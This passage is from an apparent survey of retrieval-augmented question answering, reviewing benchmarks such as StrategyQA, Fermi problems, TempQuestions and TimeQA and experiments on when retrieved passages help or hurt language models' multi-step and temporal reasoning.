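With samples this small, the margins of error are about four to eight percentage points. Nearly a fifth of the questions don't have both intended properties, mostly because their wording already states the steps. The experts disagreed outright with only 2% of the answers. For another 4%, the question was ambiguous or they couldn't find a definite answer.

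The experts who scored 87% were the researchers themselves, so other people might do worse. The researchers could look at a question's decomposition, and did so for 14% of the questions. Ten of their 13 errors came from failing to find evidence, and the other three came from ambiguous wording. They had little trouble choosing a plan. They made only 1.25 searches per question on average, fewer than the 2.3 paragraphs the decompositions call for, so they must have known many of the facts already.

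### The 2021 retrieval experiment

Geva and colleagues then tested how much retrieval helped a model of the time. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model from Facebook, and trained it on three other question-answering datasets before StrategyQA. The search method was BM25, which scores passages by shared words much as tf-idf does. The model read the question along with the results and answered yes or no:

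| Text the model received | Gold paragraphs in the top ten results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.6% |
| Results of a search with the question | 17.4% | 63.6% |
| Results of searches with BART's decomposition | 19.5% | 61.7% |
| Results of searches with the gold decomposition | 28.2% | 62.0% |
| The gold paragraphs themselves | – | 70.7% |

Always giving the more common answer would have scored 53.9%. The first four accuracies are effectively equal, because they varied by one or two points from run to run and the test set has only 490 questions. So searching made no measurable difference, even with a correct plan, while providing the gold paragraphs added about seven points.

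Finding the evidence was one difficulty. The researchers examined the results for 50 decomposition steps and found that most failures came from BM25's reliance on matching words, for example when a paragraph used a synonym. The question writers had never seen the paragraphs, so their questions shared few words with the evidence, as the researchers had intended.

Some of the other failures arose because each step of the gold decompositions went to the search engine with its placeholder still in it. For the Prius, the third query would have been for the melting point of "#2" rather than of a named material. Self-Ask fills in the earlier answer before it searches, so the 28.2% probably understates what a step-by-step search could find.

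The recall figures also somewhat understate how well the search worked, because several paragraphs can answer the same step. When people searched for the evidence, they recovered only 51% of the gold paragraphs without the decomposition and 59% with it. BM25 found about a third as many as people did when it searched with the question, and about half as many with the decomposition. But the model's input was limited to 512 tokens, which is less than ten paragraphs usually contain, so some of the gold paragraphs that the search found may never have reached it.

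Drawing the conclusion was a separate difficulty. Even when given the gold paragraphs, the model scored 16 points below the experts. Adding the last step of the gold decomposition, with the model's own answers to the earlier steps filled in, raised accuracy only to 72.0%. Some of the gap comes from incomplete evidence, since one worker's paragraphs were enough to answer only 79% of questions.

The rest probably reflects how the model has to use the paragraphs. In HotpotQA, the answer is usually a name or date that the model can copy from a gold passage. No passage contains the answer to a StrategyQA question. An article on penguins describes their habitat without mentioning Miami, so the model has to connect the two.

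A model would get about half of yes/no questions right by guessing, so the seven-point gain suggests that the gold paragraphs helped with about 14% of the questions.

### Fermi problems: estimates with many routes

Fermi problems take their name from the physicist Enrico Fermi. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected 928 of them from websites, quizzes and student competitions. Each comes with one worked solution, made up of supporting facts and a short program that calculates the answer from them. The researchers also generated 10,000 simpler problems from templates, such as how many of one object fit in another.

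The high-five question has no reliable source to look up, but it has many reasonable routes. Suppose James has played 1,900 games and gave 50 high fives at each. That makes 95,000. Someone else might count days instead and assume 60 high fives a day, 250 days a year, for 24 years, which makes 360,000. Neither estimate is clearly wrong, so an exact-match score would be meaningless. Kalyan and colleagues instead follow the competitions, which take off a third of a point for each order of magnitude, or factor of ten, between the two numbers. For a predicted answer $A'$ and a reference answer $A$, the score is

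$$\max\left\{0,\; 1-\tfrac{1}{3}\left|\log_{10}\frac{A'}{A}\right|\right\}.$$

If the reference answer is 95,000, an answer of 360,000 scores about 0.81. An answer off by a factor of a thousand or more scores zero.

The steps of a Fermi problem are often Fermi problems too. To estimate how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest, one can divide the mountain's volume by a truck's. One then has to estimate the mountain's volume, for instance by treating it as a cone. One could also estimate the number of trucks for Mount Rainier and multiply by the number of Rainiers that would fit in Everest. A system that compares a model's steps with a single gold solution would mark one of these methods as wrong.

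The vocabulary gap is large here as well. The questions contain 3.7 nouns on average, and the supporting facts and sub-questions add about four more, so a search with the question's words misses much of what a solver needs. *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023) found that retrieval with the original question helped or made little difference on most datasets but sharply lowered scores on Fermi problems, and turned it off for those problems. A search about James and high fives probably returns passages about his career that don't help with the calculation, and a model may try to use them anyway.

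Giving a model the right facts can help, but an early experiment shows that it depends on how the model uses them. Kalyan and colleagues trained Google's T5 on both sets of problems and had it either give a number directly or write a program to calculate one. Its average scores on the real problems were:

| What the model received | Direct answer | Answer from a program |
|---|---|---|
| The question and only the relevant facts | 0.16 | 0.36 |
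| The same, with distractors bringing the total to 20 facts | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| The question alone | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Always answering 1,000 scores 0.22, so the direct answers were no better than a constant guess. The facts helped only when the model wrote out the calculation, and they also revealed part of the plan. For the weekly water use of a school, the facts are the number of days in a week, the number of students and each student's daily water use, which leaves only the multiplication.

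Most of this benefit disappeared when the list also contained facts from similar problems, which are harder to ignore than unrelated facts because they could belong in the calculation. Facts from randomly chosen problems did no harm. T5 is far weaker than current models, so its low scores are mainly of historical interest.

### What common sense has to supply

StrategyQA questions can depend on obscure facts, although people often describe both they and Fermi problems as tests of common sense. "Did the 40th president of the United States forward lolcats to his friends?" requires knowing that the president was Ronald Reagan, that he died in 2004, and roughly when captioned pictures of cats became popular online. The phrase "the 40th president" explicitly points to a bridge entity, but the solver needs common sense to realize that the dates matter.

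For other questions, common sense supplies the facts too. Anyone who knows that watermelons don't grow on ice can answer "Are more watermelons grown in Texas than in Antarctica?" without harvest statistics. Search engines are of limited help in finding such knowledge because writers rarely state what every reader knows.

Fermi problems require common sense at more points. To estimate the number of pizza delivery drivers in Chicago, a solver can easily look up the city's population, but has to judge how often people order pizza and how many deliveries one driver can make. The solver also has to decide what to ignore. For example, an estimate of how far the sea would rise if all ice melted should leave out floating ice, because only ice on land raises the sea level.

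Retrieval can therefore provide some of the information needed to answer these questions, but it doesn't normally show which steps to take, whereas the wording of an explicit question does.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model could answer no to the Aristotle question from the false premise that philosophers avoided machines and still get full credit. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes this as a limitation of its tests on commonsense questions. On math problems with numerical answers, the researchers read 50 chains of thought that had led to a correct answer and found only one with wrong reasoning. Guessing the right number is much harder than guessing which of two answers is right.

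Fermi problems also require numbers, but their scoring is generous enough that a lucky answer can score well. One problem in Kalyan and colleagues' dataset asks how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment. The reference solution multiplies 1.27 million people airborne worldwide by Europe's 6.7% share of the Earth, which gives about 85,000. T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by "around 10 stations in Europe" and got 100,000, which scored 0.98 even though the calculation is meaningless.

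In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models' written reasoning is correct. Three models of the time answered questions from StrategyQA, MuSiQue, a set of Fermi problems and a set of questions about sports. Five annotators then judged whether Wikipedia supported each factual step and whether each conclusion followed from the steps before it.

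Only 200 of the 1,002 chains passed on every step. At least one factual claim lacked full support in 77.3% of the chains, and 18.5% contained a logical error. The share with false claims is lower, because the annotators saw at most three paragraphs per claim and Wikipedia seldom covers the estimates in Fermi problems. When Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 unsupported steps, they found that 19 were false and 21 were true. Still, these models appear to have had trouble with factual claims more often than with logic, and good passages could correct factual errors.

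Better reasoning may also do little to improve StrategyQA scores. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), a model wrote 40 chains of thought for each question, and a set of automatic checks picked the best one. On StrategyQA, this improved accuracy by 1.18 points over picking a chain at random, the smallest gain on any of the nine datasets. The gain was 25.68 points on a task that involves joining the last letters of words. The yes/no format may explain part of the difference, since a bad chain and a good one often end in the same answer. But the checks may also have been poor at recognizing good reasoning about everyday facts.

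### Scores since 2023

The first generation of chatbots did slightly worse on StrategyQA with retrieval than without it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models*, had two OpenAI models write a chain of thought under three conditions:

| Model | No retrieval | One search | IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 71.2% | 69.4% | 67.7% |
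| ChatGPT, March 2023 version | 61.4% | 57.2% | 55.5% |

The retriever in the one-search condition compared vectors that represent meaning, so unlike BM25 it didn't depend on exact word matches. The losses are small, especially for text-davinci-003, but Llama-2-13B also had a small drop. In one example, a model correctly recalled that German Shepherds often work as guide dogs, then changed to a wrong answer after reading passages that were on topic but didn't settle the question.

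Wang and colleagues also tried searching only when a model seemed to need it, which they judged by how retrieval had affected similar training questions. Their best version scored 71.6% and 62.0%. Skipping unnecessary searches removed the loss, but the remaining searches barely helped.

By 2026, much smaller models had far higher scores, at least when they received the facts. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, tested ten open models with one chain of thought per question. Four of them show the pattern:

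| Model | StrategyQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 91.4% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 95.8% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 94.2% | 71.6% | 81.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 94.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 60.8% |

The models were tested under very different conditions on StrategyQA, which may be why it looks like the easiest of the four datasets. On the other three, they had to find the evidence among distractors and produce a short answer. On StrategyQA, they received only the relevant facts, as listed by the question writer. Those facts also reveal most of the steps needed to answer the question. A model that reads when Aristotle died and when the laptop appeared doesn't have to work out that dates matter. The scores therefore show that current models can draw the conclusion from the supplied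 facts, which RoBERTa often couldn't do even with gold paragraphs, but not that they can find the evidence.

This version of the test leaves little room for improvement. If 2% of the listed answers are wrong and 4% of the questions have no clear answer, a perfect system would agree with the answer key about 96% of the time, and Gemma already scores 95.8%. A model with the writer's facts could score higher by interpreting an ambiguous question as the writer did, or even by repeating the writer's mistake.

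Some of these questions may also have been in the models' training data. According to the Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the dataset, the public test file leaves out the answers, facts and decompositions. Gao and colleagues needed answers and facts, so they probably used questions from the public training file, which has included both since 2021. We can't tell from the scores how much any exposure helped.

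Current models also need little written reasoning for StrategyQA. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, combined several questions into one prompt, using only questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three. The models then wrote less about each question, and their accuracy fell on math and science problems but not on StrategyQA or a set of simple factual questions. The StrategyQA questions that were left out may be harder and need more written reasoning.

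More discussion can even make the answers worse. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), several copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model questioned each other before answering, but did no better on StrategyQA than one copy alone. Their conversations sometimes drifted to a related but irrelevant reading of the question. Gao and colleagues had the copies debate opposing sides, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 95.8% to 39.8%, worse than guessing. Because there are only two possible answers, this format requires one side to defend the wrong answer.

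Finding evidence remains much harder when the collection is large. *LakeQA* has 1,007 questions over about 40 million Wikipedia pages and US government files, and each question needs 13 documents on average. One question starts from a Brooklyn neighborhood and leads through lists of schools, class sizes and records of violent incidents. The question writers replaced terms that would identify the files, so an agent has to discover which files exist. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, scored 18.4% on exact match. Most failures across the seven models tested occurred because the model never found or opened the documents it needed.

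## Temporal questions: when the right fact depends on the date

The answer to "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" depends on dates that the question doesn't mention. Many other questions ask explicitly about a time, and they are hard because the relevant facts change. More than thirty people have governed Oregon, so "Who is the governor of Oregon?" has had more than thirty correct answers. A model that finds a true statement about one of them still has to check whether it holds for the date in question.

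### The four classes of TempQuestions

The benchmark TempQuestions (2018) has 1,271 questions, which its creators selected from three older datasets. In a paper on a system for answering them, Jia, Abujabal and colleagues (2019), in *TEQUILA*, count a question as temporal if it contains a time expression such as "in 2009", contains a signal word such as "before" or "during", or asks for a time. TempQuestions sorts them into four classes:

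| Class | How the time appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit time | As a date | Which movie did Jaco Van Dormael direct in 2009? |
| Implicit time | As an event | Who was governor of Oregon when *Shanghai Noon* was released? |
| Ordinal | As a position in a sequence | Who is the first husband of Julia Roberts? |
| Temporal answer | As the thing to find | When did Francesco Sabatini start working on the Puerta de San Vicente? |

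The first example comes from TimeQuestions, a successor with about 16,000 questions. Jia, Pramanik and colleagues (2021) compiled it and note in *Complex Temporal Question Answering on Knowledge Graphs* that a question can belong to several classes. For example, a question about Julie Andrews's first film after her divorce has both an ordinal and an implicit time.

Many of the questions in TempQuestions need no reasoning about time. In *A Benchmark for Generalizable and Interpretable Temporal Question Answering over Knowledge Bases*, Neelam, Sharma and colleagues (2022) found Wikidata answers for 839 of them and rated 563, or 67%, as simple, such as when the film *Titanic* came out. Another 225 require comparing two events or taking one further step, and 51 require more than that. A score on the whole set therefore shows little about whether a system can compare dates. The implicit class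 tests this more directly, but Jia, Christmann and Weikum, in *Tiq*, count only 209 such questions in the dataset.

### Finding the governor of Oregon

The question about *Shanghai Noon* takes three steps:

1. Date the event. The film, a western with Jackie Chan, came out on May 26, 2000.
2. List the people who held the office, with their terms. Around that time they were Barbara Roberts (1991–1995), John Kitzhaber (1995–2003) and Ted Kulongoski (2003–2011).
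3. Pick the term that contains the date. The answer is Kitzhaber.

If the event lasts for some time, as the Cold War did, the last step compares two periods. A term from $b_1$ to $e_1$ overlaps an event from $b_2$ to $e_2$ if

$$b_1 \le e_2 \quad\text{and}\quad b_2 \le e_1.$$

Several terms can pass this test, so "Who was US president during the Cold War?" has several correct answers.

The release date links the two lookups, much as a bridge entity does, but a small error in it often does no harm. A model that dates the film to 1999 or 2001 still gives the right answer, Kitzhaber. This matters because small errors are common. In *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) collected questions whose answers are dates or durations and found that the models' most frequent error was to be off by one, which exact match scores the same as being off by a hundred.

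Near the end of a term, a small error can change the answer. A model that confuses the film with its sequel, *Shanghai Knights*, gets a date in February 2003, a month after Kulongoski took office.

TempQuestions classes the question of who was governor of Oregon when *Shanghai Noon* was released as implicit, but its reasoning steps are explicit. It decomposes into "When was *Shanghai Noon* released?" and "Who was governor of Oregon in #1?" Neither step needs a content word that isn't in the original question, which makes the steps explicit by Geva and colleagues' rule of thumb. Only the date is missing from the question, and it can be found by looking up the film's release.

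Other temporal questions hide their steps. Jia and colleagues give the example "Under which coaches did Neymar play in Barcelona?" The question doesn't mention time, so their own definition, which is based on wording, would exclude it. To answer it, a reader has to realize that a coach counts only if his time at the club overlaps with Neymar's. "Who was president of the US when Douglas Bravo was a teenager?" falls in between, because the reader has to work out the years from Bravo's birth date and the age range of a teenager. Temporal questions can therefore have explicit or implicit steps, however they express the time.

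When the steps are explicit, a program can extract them with simple rules. TEQUILA splits a question at a signal word such as "before", so "where did neymar play before he joined barcelona?" becomes one question about his teams and another about when he joined Barcelona. An existing question-answering system looks up both answers in Freebase, a knowledge base, and TEQUILA compares the dates. On implicit-time questions, TEQUILA raised one such system's F1 from 14.5 to 29.3 but lowered another's from 27.0 to 15.7.

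The rules for splitting questions can fail on small details of wording. In a question about where the Pilgrims came from "before landing in america", the program treated "landing" as a noun and split the question wrongly. Even after a correct split, "before" can be ambiguous. The answer to "Which teams did Neymar play for before joining PSG?" should include all his earlier clubs, but if "teams" is changed to "team", the answer is probably only the last one.

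For SYGMA, a system that Neelam and colleagues tested on 175 questions, comparing the dates was much easier than matching the question to the database. Its F1 was 0.47, and rose only to 0.52 when they gave it a correct logical form of the question. Adding the correct database entries for the people and things in the question raised F1 to 0.60, and adding the correct relations raised it to 0.92.

*Faithful Temporal Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources* (2024) later introduced FAITH, a system that turns the event into a separate question and answers that first, as Self-Ask does with a bridge entity. The team tested it on TIQ, a set of 10,000 questions with implicit times. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *FAITH method* page, FAITH's top-ranked answer was correct 49.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the 2023 version of GPT-4.

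### True passages about the wrong date

Retrieved text can be accurate and still mislead a model on these questions. A passage saying that Ted Kulongoski was governor of Oregon from 2003 to 2011 is true and on topic, but it gives the wrong answer to the *Shanghai Noon* question. Checking it against other sources wouldn't help, because they would confirm it.

A search with the original question is likely to return passages about the wrong governor. The words "governor of Oregon" match text about every governor, and "Shanghai Noon" matches only text about the film. If the search engine favors recent pages, the current governor will probably come first. The model may then answer with that name, especially if it hasn't yet found the film's release date.

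Even a search that includes the year, such as "governor of Oregon 2000", can miss the best passage. A biography that gives Kitzhaber's term as 1995 to 2003 doesn't contain "2000", so the year doesn't help a keyword search rank it above a biography of Kulongoski. The model has to infer that 2000 falls between 1995 and 2003.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Question Answering as Programming for Solving Time-Sensitive Questions*, give an example in which the right and wrong answers are in the same passage. The question asks who was married to the Norwegian poet Arnulf Øverland in May and June 1944. The passage describes three marriages:

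| Spouse | Marriage |
|---|---|
| Hildur Arntzen | 1918 to 1939 |
| Bartholine Eufemia Leganger | 1940 to 1945, though they separated early |
| Margrete Aamot Øverland | From June 1945 |

The answer is Leganger. GPT-3.5 had the passage but answered Margrete Aamot Øverland, who did not marry him until 1945. Another method, ReAct, lets the model search Wikipedia and look up words on the page. The model looked up "1944" and "spouse", found neither, and stopped without an answer. A gold passage can thus contain its own distractors, and removing every other passage would not have prevented GPT-3.5's error.

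Zhu and colleagues' remedy, QAaP, has the model write each fact as a line of code with a start and end date. A program discards facts whose dates don't appear in the text and picks the one that best matches the question's dates. They compared it with the other methods on TempQuestions and on TimeQA, a dataset about facts that change. In its hard part, the text doesn't state the time in question directly. The exact-match scores with GPT-3.5 were:

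| Method | TempQuestions, explicit times only | TimeQA, easy | TimeQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, from memory | 49.8 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| ReAct, with search | 28.0 | 34.3 | 25.1 |
| QAaP, with search | 60.3 | 48.2 | 39.6 |

Searching with ReAct lowered the score on TempQuestions by more than 20 points, although these questions state their dates. It helped on TimeQA, probably because the model remembered fewer of those facts. QAaP also searched Wikipedia and did better than memory alone, so the drop on TempQuestions came from how the model searched and read with ReAct.

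Most of QAaP's advantage seems to come from writing out dated facts and checking them. When the model itself chose the answer from the checked list, the score fell by only 1 point on TempQuestions and 3.2 points on the hard part of TimeQA. Zhu and colleagues left out questions with implicit times because their simple search engine would have struggled to identify the right song, film or person. Their results therefore don't cover questions like the one about *Shanghai Noon*.

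### Rethinking with retrieval

He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *Rethinking with Retrieval*, did test implicit times, and used retrieval to choose among answers that a model had already written. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-3 answers the question about ten times, writing a chain of thought each time. Some randomness in its choice of words makes the chains differ.
2. For each sentence of a chain, the system retrieves evidence. For StrategyQA it searches Wikipedia. For TempQuestions it finds the Wikidata entries for the names in the sentence and turns their dated facts into short sentences.
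3. Smaller models score how well the evidence supports each sentence, and these scores add up to a score for the chain.
4. The system adds up the scores of all chains that reach the same answer, and the answer with the highest total wins.

If chain $R_i$ ends in answer $P_i$ and has a support score of $f(R_i)$, the final answer is

$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_{P} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(P_i = P)\, f(R_i),$$

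where $\mathbb{1}(P_i = P)$ is 1 if the chain gives answer $P$ and 0 otherwise. Setting every $f(R_i)$ to 1 turns this into a majority vote, so comparing the two shows what the evidence adds.

Suppose six reasoning chains answer Kulongoski and four answer Kitzhaber. A majority vote picks Kulongoski. But if the Kulongoski chains date his term from 1999 to 2007, Wikidata won't support that claim. If each of those chains gets an illustrative score of 1.5 and each of the others gets 2.5, Kitzhaber wins by a total of 10 to 9.

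The method is less useful if the chains give Kulongoski's real term, 2003 to 2011, but wrongly conclude that he was governor in 2000. These chains can score as well as the Kitzhaber chains because their facts are true and the formula doesn't compare the release date with the term. For temporal questions, He and colleagues dropped the part of the score that measures contradiction because it was unreliable on sentences made from Wikidata's dated facts. The method also can't produce an answer that none of the chains gave.

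They tested the method on 229 StrategyQA questions and 169 TempQuestions questions with implicit times and a single answer. The *Shanghai Noon* question was one of the worked examples in the prompt, so it wasn't part of the test. The results, with accuracy for StrategyQA and exact match for TempQuestions, were:

| Method | StrategyQA | TempQuestions, implicit times |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no examples | 58.1% | 28.4% |
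| Answer only, with examples | 63.3% | 29.6% |
| One chain of thought | 65.9% | 33.1% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 37.3% |
| Rethinking with retrieval | 77.7% | 39.1% |

On both sets, the vote added more correct answers than retrieval did. On the temporal questions, retrieval raised the number of correct answers from 63 to 66. Even if it fixed three answers and spoiled none, two equally good methods would produce a split that uneven by chance a quarter of the time, so the result is no real evidence that retrieval helped with implicit times.

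The gain of ten answers on StrategyQA is somewhat stronger evidence. However, He and colleagues chose their search method, BM25, because it did best on the same 229 questions, so the 77.7% may be a little too high. Another retriever, DPR, which compares meanings, gave only 58.5%, far below a majority vote with no evidence.

Searching with the original question instead of the model's own sentences removed the gain. StrategyQA accuracy fell to 73.4%, the same as the majority vote, and the temporal score fell to 36.7%, one fewer correct answer than the majority vote. IRCoT also found more of the evidence when it searched with the model's own sentences.

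Better evidence would have improved this way of using evidence only slightly, since accuracy rose only to 79.9% with the paragraphs people had collected for StrategyQA. When the prompt gave GPT-3 the question writers' facts, a single chain of thought reached 91.7%, although those facts also reveal most of the steps. OpenAI has retired this GPT-3 model too, so the scores are dated.

### Several times in one question

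Tan, Ng and Bing (2023) introduced Complex-TR, a dataset of about 10,800 questions generated from Wikidata, in *Towards Robust Temporal Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They use "multi-hop" for questions with several time expressions, which differs from the usual meaning. They therefore call "Where was Lynne Bowker educated 15 years before June 2005?" multi-hop, although it takes one subtraction and one lookup. "What team did Kobe Bryant play for before the LA Lakers?" counts as single-hop because it implies only one date.

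The main test uses 329 questions that people had checked against web articles. GPT-4 answered them in two settings, and an answer counted only if it listed every correct name and no others:

| What GPT-4 received | One time expression | Several |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant dated facts | 67.1% | 51.6% |
| Web articles | 19.6% | 14.0% |

When models were given the facts, the 15-point gap was unlikely to be due to chance, so the extra time expressions made the questions harder. When they were given web articles instead, the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance, and extracting the facts was the bigger problem. The articles for each question averaged about 94,000 words, more than most models could then read at once.

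GPT-4 could confuse periods even with a short list of facts. When asked who employed the physicist Hans Kramers in September 1931, it answered Delft University of Technology and Leiden University. Kramers had started at Delft in January 1931, but he only joined Leiden in 1934. The other correct answer was Utrecht University, where he worked from 1926 to 1934.

A much smaller model could learn to make these comparisons. Tan and colleagues trained T5-large on 51,451 questions about invented people and organizations, then on the dataset's training questions. With the facts supplied, it scored 95.1% on questions with one time expression and 85.0% on those with several. Its training used the same templates as the test, while GPT-4 was given one example, so these scores don't show that T5 is better at temporal reasoning in general. With the web articles, the best version scored only 49.0% and 31.2%.

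The ordinary exact-match score misses many of these errors because it gives full credit for any one correct answer. On questions with several answers, GPT-4 scored 91.4% by that measure but listed the complete set only 50.0% of the time.

### Outdated passages and changing answers

General tests of search engines rarely include time-sensitive questions. *Efficient Temporal-aware Matryoshka Adaptation for Temporal Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that only 1.54% (about 53) of the 3,452 test questions in one version of Natural Questions are time-sensitive. A retriever could therefore fail on all of them and lose less than two points out of 100.

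*TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require reasoning about time, measures the effect on answers more directly. Llama-3-70B answered the questions with and without retrieved documents, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much of a reference answer it covered. The average score without documents was 77.3. Documents from every retriever lowered the average, and BM25 lowered it the most, by 3.5 points. The correct documents raised it to 80.5.

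*TEMPO* suggests that documents covering only part of the relevant time misled the model. This is plausible, but the scores don't test it, and irrelevant text can also make a model do worse. The two explanations are hard to separate because even the correct documents added only 3.2 points. Llama-3-70B is from 2024, and current models may answer more of the questions without documents or be less affected by unhelpful ones.

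Preferring the newest passage is a poor general remedy. It works for "Who is the governor of Oregon?", where an old page is outdated, but for the *Shanghai Noon* question the newest pages are misleading. *TimelyRAG* (2026) reorders search results by whether they were valid at the time the question concerns. This improved retrieval on a set of time-sensitive questions. Scores didn't change on a set of financial questions that concern no particular time, because the method doesn't reorder results for such questions.

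A filter of this kind needs the time the question refers to. When that time is implicit, the system first has to find the film's release date, so the filter can help only with the second lookup. The filter also needs the time when each passage was true, which is harder to determine in some collections. The survey *It's High Time* (2025) distinguishes collections spread over time, such as news archives, from collections of undated documents, where a reader has to work out the order of events from the text. An undated page that mentions "Governor Kulongoski", for example, contains little that a filter could use to date it.

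*TEMPO*'s answer scores also combine errors in finding evidence with errors in using it. *TempBench* (Caldarini, 2026) separates the two for 8,710 multi-hop temporal questions built from Wikidata. Each question comes with the facts that support its answer and two kinds of wrong evidence, so researchers can score a system's retrieval even when it answers incorrectly.

The answer key can become outdated too. A question about Oregon's current governor needs a new answer after each change of office, unlike a question about who governed the state in May 2000. Some of the Freebase answers in TempQuestions may be out of date, and Freebase is no longer maintained. Neelam and colleagues therefore wrote a Wikidata query for each of their 839 questions so that anyone can rerun it to update the answer.

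Other benchmarks build such updates into their design. According to *RARE* (2025), PAT-Questions reruns its Wikidata queries automatically, while RealtimeQA takes new questions from news quizzes every week. New questions also make it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. But updated answers test a system fairly only if the documents it searches are equally current. A system that searches HotpotQA's 2017 copy of Wikipedia, for example, will still find that Buddy Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings.

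## One experiment across question types: good, weak and random passages

Most of the studies described so far tested one kind of question at a time. They used different models, search engines and scoring rules, so a gain from retrieval on HotpotQA is hard to compare with a loss on StrategyQA. In 2023, Yoran and colleagues gave the same model explicit and implicit questions and varied the passages it received.

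### One model, four kinds of passage

The model, Llama-2-13B, answered 500 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and StrategyQA, about 120 from Bamboogle, and 286 Fermi problems. It also answered 500 single-hop questions from Natural Questions for comparison.

The model worked in the Self-Ask format described earlier, with four to six worked examples in the prompt and one passage from each search. There were four conditions:

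1. **No passages.** The model answered from memory.
2. **Top result.** The system used Google's first result, adding "en.wikipedia.org" to each query to favor Wikipedia.
3. **Low-ranked result.** The system used the last result the search service returned, which was ninth on average. Such a passage is usually on topic but less useful.
4. **Random passage.** The system used the top result for a different question or sub-question from the same dataset.

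A random passage is ordinary, well-written text. For a 2WikiMultihopQA question, it might be a biography of someone the question isn't about, full of names and dates that look like possible answers.

The scores below are F1 for 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, accuracy for StrategyQA, and the order-of-magnitude score, multiplied by 100, for Fermi problems:

| Passages | 2WikiMultihopQA | Bamboogle | StrategyQA | Fermi |
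|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 47.4 | 65.6 | 27.7 |
| Top result | 56.0 | 68.0 | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Low-ranked result | 33.0 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 24.0 |
| Random | 27.0 | 39.5 | 58.4 | 22.1 |

The top result added 24.0 and 20.6 points on the two explicit datasets, far more than chance could explain, even with Bamboogle's few questions. It lowered the score on StrategyQA by 3.5 points and made no real difference on Fermi problems.

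The StrategyQA loss is 17 or 18 questions out of 500, so on its own it could be due to chance. But accuracy stayed below 65.6 with all four prompts that Yoran and colleagues tried and with both of their search methods. In the 2023 tests of selective retrieval described earlier, two OpenAI models also lost a few points on StrategyQA when given search results.

Random passages lowered all four scores by five to eight points. In raw points, the two kinds of question therefore differ much more in how much good passages help than in how much bad ones hurt.

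The benefit also depends on the search engine. Yoran and colleagues repeated the test with ColBERTv2, an open-source retriever, on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The gain fell from 24.0 points to 10.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and from 20.6 points to 2.6 (about three questions) on Bamboogle. Explicit wording makes it easier to write a good query, but a weaker search engine may still fail to find the passage.

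### Examples with passages made random passages more harmful

The prompts that produced these scores used worked examples without passages, even when the model received passages for the question it had to answer. Yoran and colleagues also tried three prompts with passages in the examples: one used top results, one used low-ranked results, and one used a mixture.

One example for Natural Questions asks how the Big Red One, a US Army division, got its name. The answer is its shoulder patch. In the prompt with top results, the passage mentions the red "1" on the patch. In the prompt with low-ranked results, the passage is about one of the division's regiments setting sail, so the answer has to come from memory.

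The choice of prompt made a large difference when the test passages were random:

| Dataset | No passages at all | Random, examples without passages | Random, examples with top results | Random, examples with low-ranked results | Random, mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.0 | 27.0 | 13.7 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 39.5 | 24.7 | 34.8 | 26.3 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 58.4 | 53.4 | 57.0 | 52.7 |
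| Fermi | 27.7 | 22.1 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 13.8 |

If the passage in every example supports the answer, the model probably learns to look for its answer in the passage, even if the passage is irrelevant. Examples with low-ranked results hurt performance less on most datasets, perhaps because the model learned from them that an answer can come from outside the passage.

When the test passages were top results, examples that also had top results scored more than two points lower than examples without passages, averaged over all five datasets. StrategyQA was the exception, where examples with top results scored 63.8 and those without passages scored 62.1.

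The larger Llama-2-70B had the same weakness. On Natural Questions, it scored 38.4 from memory. Adding random passages lowered its score to 33.6 when the examples contained no passages and to 28.8 when they contained top results.

### Correcting for guesses and unfinished runs

With the mixed prompt, random passages cost 14.5 points on 2WikiMultihopQA (from 32.0 to 17.5) and 12.9 on StrategyQA (from 65.6 to 52.7). The losses look similar, but guessing alone scores about 50 on StrategyQA. By the earlier formula for yes/no questions, an accuracy of $s$ means that the model can answer a share

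$$k = 2s - 1.$$

By this estimate, the share of StrategyQA questions that Llama could answer fell by about five sixths, from 31.2% to 5.4%. With 500 questions, its score of 52.7 is indistinguishable from guessing. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Llama lost 45% of its score, but this understates the damage because some of the original 32.0 points came from guesses on comparison questions.

A second distortion comes from runs that never reached an answer. Yoran and colleagues stopped each run after five steps, although their questions need only two to four. With top results, the model failed to finish on 0.4% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 1.2% of StrategyQA questions. With random passages, it failed to finish on 37.0% and 34.4%, usually because it got stuck in a loop. These figures appear to be for the mixed prompt.

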